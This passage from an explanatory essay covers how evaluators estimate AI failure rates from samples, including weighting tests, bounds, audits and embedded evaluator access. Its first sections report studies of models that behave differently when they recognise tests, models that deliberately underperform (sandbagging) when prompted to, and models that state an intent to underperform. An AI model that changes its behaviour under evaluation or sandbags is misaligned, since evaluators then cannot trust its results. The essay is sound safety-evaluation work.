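Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate these effects. They found 5,000 neurons whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held each at its average level from the rest of the reasoning. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. In QwQ-32B, refusals also became less common, but this happened even among responses that would not have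 mentioned a test. The drop in mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

The researchers then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals, and the model still rarely mentioned tests. At least half of the apparent effect of awareness therefore came from these neurons also promoting refusal directly. The other half could come from another side effect or from reduced unspoken awareness, since the intervention also weakened an internal signal of that awareness. Earlier steering experiments did not separate these effects, so they probably overstate how much awareness itself matters.

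Other researchers have edited the written reasoning instead, with mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on open models' answers.

Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning does not always stop the model from behaving differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models that researchers had trained to add more labels for data types when writing code in tests. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. Because the training had created the difference, these figures show that unspoken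 awareness can affect behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

Two further studies found little sign that awareness of being tested explained their results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared hints that came from the user with hints that came from a tool. Models mentioned tests more often when the hint came from the user, so awareness could have explained the difference in faithfulness. But 11 of the 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of responses under every condition, and excluding those responses did not remove the difference. For Kimi K2.6, it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. However, excluding responses based on what the model wrote is also a form of selection, and it misses any awareness the model did not express.

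*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of answers biased by a model's own values, checks for unspoken test awareness by telling models that a prompt is part of a test. If the bias had come from models that already believed they were being tested, telling them so should have changed nothing. The researchers concluded from the results that hidden awareness was unlikely to be the cause. The method takes little effort and works on any model, but a model that only half suspected a test might also respond to being told.

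The evidence that awareness can change behaviour is fairly strong, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it changes a failure rate in ordinary use. That estimate is the second factor in the formula, so without it an evaluator cannot correct a test result for awareness, even if she knows how often the model recognises tests. Given this gap, it was reasonable for an outside evaluator, mentioned by Heidari and colleagues, to decline to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often.

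### Deliberate underperformance and ordinary sensitivity to context

The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, the estimated failure rate is too low. It may instead behave worse because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences, which makes the estimate too high. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

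Models can sandbag if the prompt gives them a reason to. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised prompts to make four older models underperform. Each model's lowest accuracy in arithmetic was between 0% and 20%. On MMLU, the lowest was 0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but 65% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the most extreme results from up to ten rounds of revision, so luck may have exaggerated some of them. They also don't measure how often models sandbag without such prompts.

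A model may also state an intention to underperform and then not do so. One of the models stated this intention on 489 MMLU questions it could normally answer, but answered only 107 of them incorrectly. A monitor that counted stated intentions would have overestimated the sandbagging by a factor of more than four.

Most differences between tests and real use probably have simpler causes. A model may give shorter answers to multiple-choice questions, or refuse more often when a request lacks the background that a real user would provide. It would do the same if a real user sent the same text. The cause makes no difference to the estimated failure rate, because either way the outcome in the test does not match the outcome in real use.

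The remedy depends on why the model behaves differently in tests. If the cause is the format of the prompts, the evaluator can copy the format of real prompts, and the error should shrink as the copies improve. A model that sandbags may respond to any remaining clue, so a more realistic test helps only if the model can no longer recognise it as a test. The evaluator can look for sandbagging by keeping the prompt's format fixed and changing only what the model believes about its situation. If performance drops when the model believes it is being tested, format cannot explain the drop. If performance does not drop, sandbagging is still possible, because the model may not have believed what the evaluator told it.

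## Which of the conditions can be checked?

Some of the conditions behind an estimated failure rate are much easier to refute with evidence than others. Anyone with the sampler's code and records can discover a wrong inclusion probability, but no amount of data from a volunteered log will show that users withheld the conversations that went badly.

### Repeating the draw

Design-based estimation requires what Nathan, in *More advanced approaches to the analysis of survey data*, calls a probability sample, in which every unit in the population has a known, positive chance of selection. A checker can test this from the sampler's files by using the frame, the code and the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) to repeat the draw, then comparing the result with the items that the evaluator graded. The same seed always produces the same random sequence, so an unexplained difference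 means that the evaluator did not follow the recorded rule.

The checker should also look for items with no chance of selection. The recorded probabilities don't show whether a filter removed conversations before the draw, for example because they were too long for the grader. Comparing the frame with an independent count of traffic can reveal these exclusions. If the servers handled 104,000 conversations and the frame lists 100,000, then 4,000 could not have entered the sample.

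The evaluator should fix the seed before anyone grades anything. In the running example, 61% of samples contain no unflagged failure, so their estimates are too low. If she graded two samples, there would be an 84% chance that at least one contained no unflagged failure. She could then publish that one, and a checker who repeated the draw would find nothing wrong.

If nobody kept the seed, the checker can still compare the sample with known facts about the frame. The employee in the earlier example skipped conversations in languages she could not read, which made up 30% of the unflagged group. A sample of 500 from that group should contain about 150 of them, and hers contains none. This check works only because the log records the language. If she had skipped conversations she found distressing, the checker could not make this comparison, because the log does not record distress.

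### Testing whether selection is informative

A model-based analyst who knows the weights can test whether her model makes them unnecessary. If selection is ignorable given the model's covariates, weighted and unweighted regressions estimate the same coefficients and differ only by chance. William DuMouchel and Greg Duncan proposed a simple test of this in 1983. The analyst adds the weight *w*, and its product with each covariate *x*, to the unweighted regression:

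*y* = *α* + *βx* + *γ*₀*w* + *γ*₁(*w* × *x*) + error

She then tests whether all the *γ* coefficients are zero. As Nathan explains, this is equivalent to testing whether the weighted and unweighted coefficients agree.

DuMouchel and Duncan applied the test to a US survey of 658 people whose weights ranged from 1 to 83. Their model explained educational attainment using 17 variables, such as parents' education and income. The test added 18 terms, one for each variable and one for the constant. These terms explained no more variation than chance would (*F* = 0.97, *p* = 0.494), so the unweighted regression was acceptable. An earlier version of the model had given *p* = 0.056, and they had responded by adding interactions between the variables. The test can therefore help an analyst improve a model, but a *p*-value obtained after revisions is weaker evidence than one from a single planned test.

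In the running example, the analyst's model would fail the test if she didn't have the flag. The failure rate falls from 20% among conversations with a weight of 2 to 0.1% among those with a weight of 198, a difference of about 11 standard errors. Once she adds the flag, every conversation in a group has the same weight, so the weight adds no information beyond the flag and the test can't be applied.

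The test assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when a log contains many conversations from each user. Nathan recommends a different version for clustered samples, in which the analyst enters each data point twice, once with a weight of 1 and once with its actual weight, and uses survey software to compare the two sets of coefficients.

Pfeffermann and Sverchkov propose two tests for small area models. To find out whether the selection of areas is informative, the analyst would ideally check whether the area weights *w_i* are related to the true area effects. She cannot observe those effects, so she uses the model's estimates *û_i*:

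*w_i* = *δ*₀ + *δ* × *û_i* + error

The analyst can then use an ordinary *t*-test of *δ* = 0 to check whether the selection of areas was informative. For selection within areas, the analyst tests whether outcomes and weights are correlated given the covariates. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov warn that the first test may have little power when the estimated effects are noisy. If a developer sampled 20 of its 40 languages and failures were rare, most of the 20 would have no failures in the sample. Their estimated effects would be nearly identical, so the regression would have little variation from which to estimate *δ*.

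All these tests look for a relation between outcomes and weights, so they cannot detect informative selection when the weights are equal, as in the sample of 100 users with ten conversations each. The tests also assume that the recorded weights are correct.

### Power when failures are rare

Suppose the evaluator favoured long conversations within the unflagged group, drawing 400 of the 19,800 long ones and 100 of the 79,200 short ones. Long conversations fail 0.4% of the time and short ones 0.025%, so the group still has 99 failures. An analyst who includes the flag but not the length, and does not use the weights, would estimate the unflagged failure rate at 0.325% on average instead of 0.1%. The analyst's overall estimate would average 0.522% instead of 0.299%.

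A test is very unlikely to detect this, because the sample contains only about 1.6 unflagged failures on average. Long conversations make up 80% of the unflagged sample, so even if selection were ignorable, each failure would have an 80% chance of being in a long conversation, and two out of two would be unremarkable. To reject ignorable selection at the usual 5% level, the analyst would need 14 failures, all in long conversations. She would have to grade about 4,300 unflagged conversations to find that many.

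Nathan points out that analysts may worry as much about wrongly ignoring the weights as about using them unnecessarily, and so may use them even when the *p*-value is well above 0.05. For rare failures, using the weights by default seems best, because a non-significant result from a sample with one or two failures provides almost no evidence about whether the weights matter.

### When the probabilities are unknown

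A volunteered log has no known weights to test. The earlier log, with 20 failures among 200 flagged conversations, came from users who were reluctant to share failures, and the true failure rate among flagged conversations was 20%. The log would have been identical if the true rate had been 10% and users had shared failures and successes equally often, so no test that uses only the log can distinguish the two cases.

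Analysts can check whether a log resembles the population in its recorded characteristics. The software that Darmon and colleagues developed at Meta does this with the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the log's average and the population's, divided by a typical standard deviation. It treats values below 0.1 as negligible. This convention is common but a poor guide for rare groups. Flagged conversations made up 0.34% of the earlier logs and 1% of all traffic. The standardized difference is only 0.08, yet ignoring it can nearly halve the estimated failure rate.

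Darmon and colleagues call weights from a known sampling design "correct by construction", while estimated weights depend on assumptions about selection. When the gap between the labeled sample and the target population is too severe for weighting, their software recommends alternatives such as collecting more labels, narrowing the target population or running a sensitivity analysis.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

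An analyst can avoid assumptions about the missing conversations by considering every failure rate they could have. Suppose a log covers 95% of traffic and has a failure rate of 0.3%:

Overall rate = 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × (failure rate outside the log)

If a log covers 95% of conversations and 0.3% of those failed, the overall failure rate is between 0.285%, if no conversation outside the log failed, and 5.285%, if they all did. The width of this range is the share of traffic missing from the log, so grading more logged conversations doesn't reduce it. If the 0.3% is estimated from a sample, sampling error makes the range slightly wider.

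The range rules out a failure rate below 0.25%, but not one of 1% or more. The log would have to cover about 99.8% of traffic to bring the upper end down to 0.5%.

Nobody expects every unlogged conversation to fail, so a sensitivity analysis asks how different the unlogged conversations would have to be to change the conclusion:

| Failure rate outside the log, relative to inside | Overall failure rate |
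|---|---|
| The same | 0.300% |
| 2 times | 0.315% |
| 5 times | 0.360% |
| 10 times | 0.435% |
| 50 times | 1.035% |

If the developer's limit for release is 0.5%, the unlogged conversations would have to fail about 14 times as often as the logged ones to exceed it. Whether this is plausible depends on which users are missing. A 14-fold difference would be surprising if the missing users differed from the others only in a privacy setting, but easier to believe if they were business customers who run the model as an agent while everyone else uses it for chat. The running example already includes a larger difference, a factor of 200 between the failure rates of flagged and unflagged conversations.

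### A small random audit

A random sample of the missing conversations is much more informative than either calculation. Suppose the developer draws 300 unlogged conversations at random, grades them and finds no failures. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, it can then be 95% confident that the failure rate among all unlogged conversations is below about 1%. The upper end of the range for the overall rate falls from 5.285% to 0.285% + 0.05 × 1%, or 0.335%.

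This audit would give only a rough upper limit on the failure rate of unlogged conversations, so it could not show that they fail as often as logged ones. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 300 conversations contain about one failure on average, so finding none is also compatible with a somewhat higher rate. A rough limit is enough because unlogged conversations are only 5% of traffic. The developer should sample only unlogged conversations, because a random sample of 300 from all traffic would include only about 15 of them.

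Conversations are usually missing for a reason. The developer may have promised not to read them, so it would have to ask users for permission. If users refused permission for 30 of the 300, those 30 would represent 0.5% of all traffic, and the upper end would rise to about 0.835% in the worst case, still far below 5.285%. If its privacy terms allow, the developer could instead run an automated grader on the selected conversations and keep only the count of failures, but it would need evidence of how often the grader makes mistakes on this traffic.

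### Checking whether tests change behaviour

After release, a developer can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by rerunning it on inputs from its own deployment, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. This comparison can reveal the effect of clues nobody has thought of, provided the rerun contains them, but it will not identify them, and opposite effects can cancel out. It also provides little evidence about other kinds of test, because a model might behave normally when it replays ordinary conversations but recognise an invented sabotage scenario from a detail that never appears in them. Rare failures again require large samples. If the failure rate were 0.299% in deployment and half that in the rerun, the developer would need about 16,000 replies from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

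Before release, an evaluator can add a possible sign of a test, such as an exam-style format or a file called solution.py, to a randomly chosen half of a set of prompts. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, so if their failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the sign affects the model's behaviour.

Finding no difference between the two halves of the experiment is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a model fails 0.3% of the time in real use but 0.15% of the time when it detects any sign of a test. If both halves contain a sign that the evaluator has overlooked, the model will fail 0.15% of the time in each, and the experiment will show no difference even though both rates are half the rate in real use.

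A developer can combine the two checks by rerunning its previous model on that model's production inputs and varying the clues for the new model. This would still miss a clue that only the new model recognises.

### What a report should disclose

Outsiders can make some of these checks themselves if the developer publishes enough about its sample:

| What to disclose | What an outsider can do with it |
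|---|---|
| The frame: what it includes, its size and the share of target traffic it covers | Calculate worst-case bounds for the missing traffic |
| The selection rule: its code, its seed and when the evaluator fixed them | Look for exclusions and, with the frame, repeat the draw |
| The inclusion probability of each sampled item, including joint selection such as several items per user | Weight the results, calculate a margin of error and test whether selection is informative |
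| Dropped runs: every attempt that crashed, timed out, met a refusal or went unreported | Bound the effect of missing outcomes and look for selective reporting |
| The grader: its version, instructions and error rates on a random subsample | Correct the rate for grading mistakes |

Dropped runs can matter even when they are few. If 30 of 1,000 runs crash and the other 970 contain 3 failures, the failure rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.3%.

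Other checks need access to the developer's systems, so an outsider usually cannot repeat a draw from private logs, audit unlogged traffic or rerun a model on production inputs. Varying clues requires only access to the model, but the results apply only to the version and settings the outsider can use. The developer's staff can run all these checks, but they may have reasons to hope for a low failure rate.

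### Do embedded evaluators get this information?

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what it describes as employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. This access should let METR inspect sampling code and records of dropped runs, if it asks for them and Anthropic has kept them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had much less access when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under earlier terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it made no redactions.

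Even when METR has good access, the public may not see the same information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose this and to publish its highest-level conclusions. That assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it does not show how Anthropic would treat sampling records. But if Anthropic redacted the inclusion probabilities behind a failure rate, readers would have to trust METR's calculation.

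Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on outside evaluators in this way. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment, and that the evidence itself should be public. Her argument is persuasive for sampling records, because statisticians can use them to check an estimate without being experts in the model.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) include access to source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, but only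 "based on what each evaluation needs". How much design information an evaluator gets therefore depends on its agreement.

METR's agreement seems the most useful for estimating a failure rate. It covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and its access includes records of the model's attempts at tasks and of misbehaviour that monitors caught. If METR also gets a complete list of the attempts, it can draw its own random sample and know each attempt's inclusion probability. But its estimate would apply to that training run, not to conversations with users.

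Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has less control over its material. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety documents. The list does not include OpenAI's rules for choosing the evaluations or transcripts. Without those rules, Transluce would be in the position of Sugden and Smith's analyst, who has the outcomes but not the design. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

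Apollo Research investigates whether models covertly work against their developers, and its terms could keep it from reporting informal selection. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee might mention skipping awkward transcripts, which is a kind of selection that written rules do not show. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it might not be able to publish what the employee said.

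Developers could publish more of this information without revealing how much traffic they have. The Hájek estimator depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, because any common factor cancels. In the running example, weights of 1 and 99 give the same failure rate as weights of 2 and 198.
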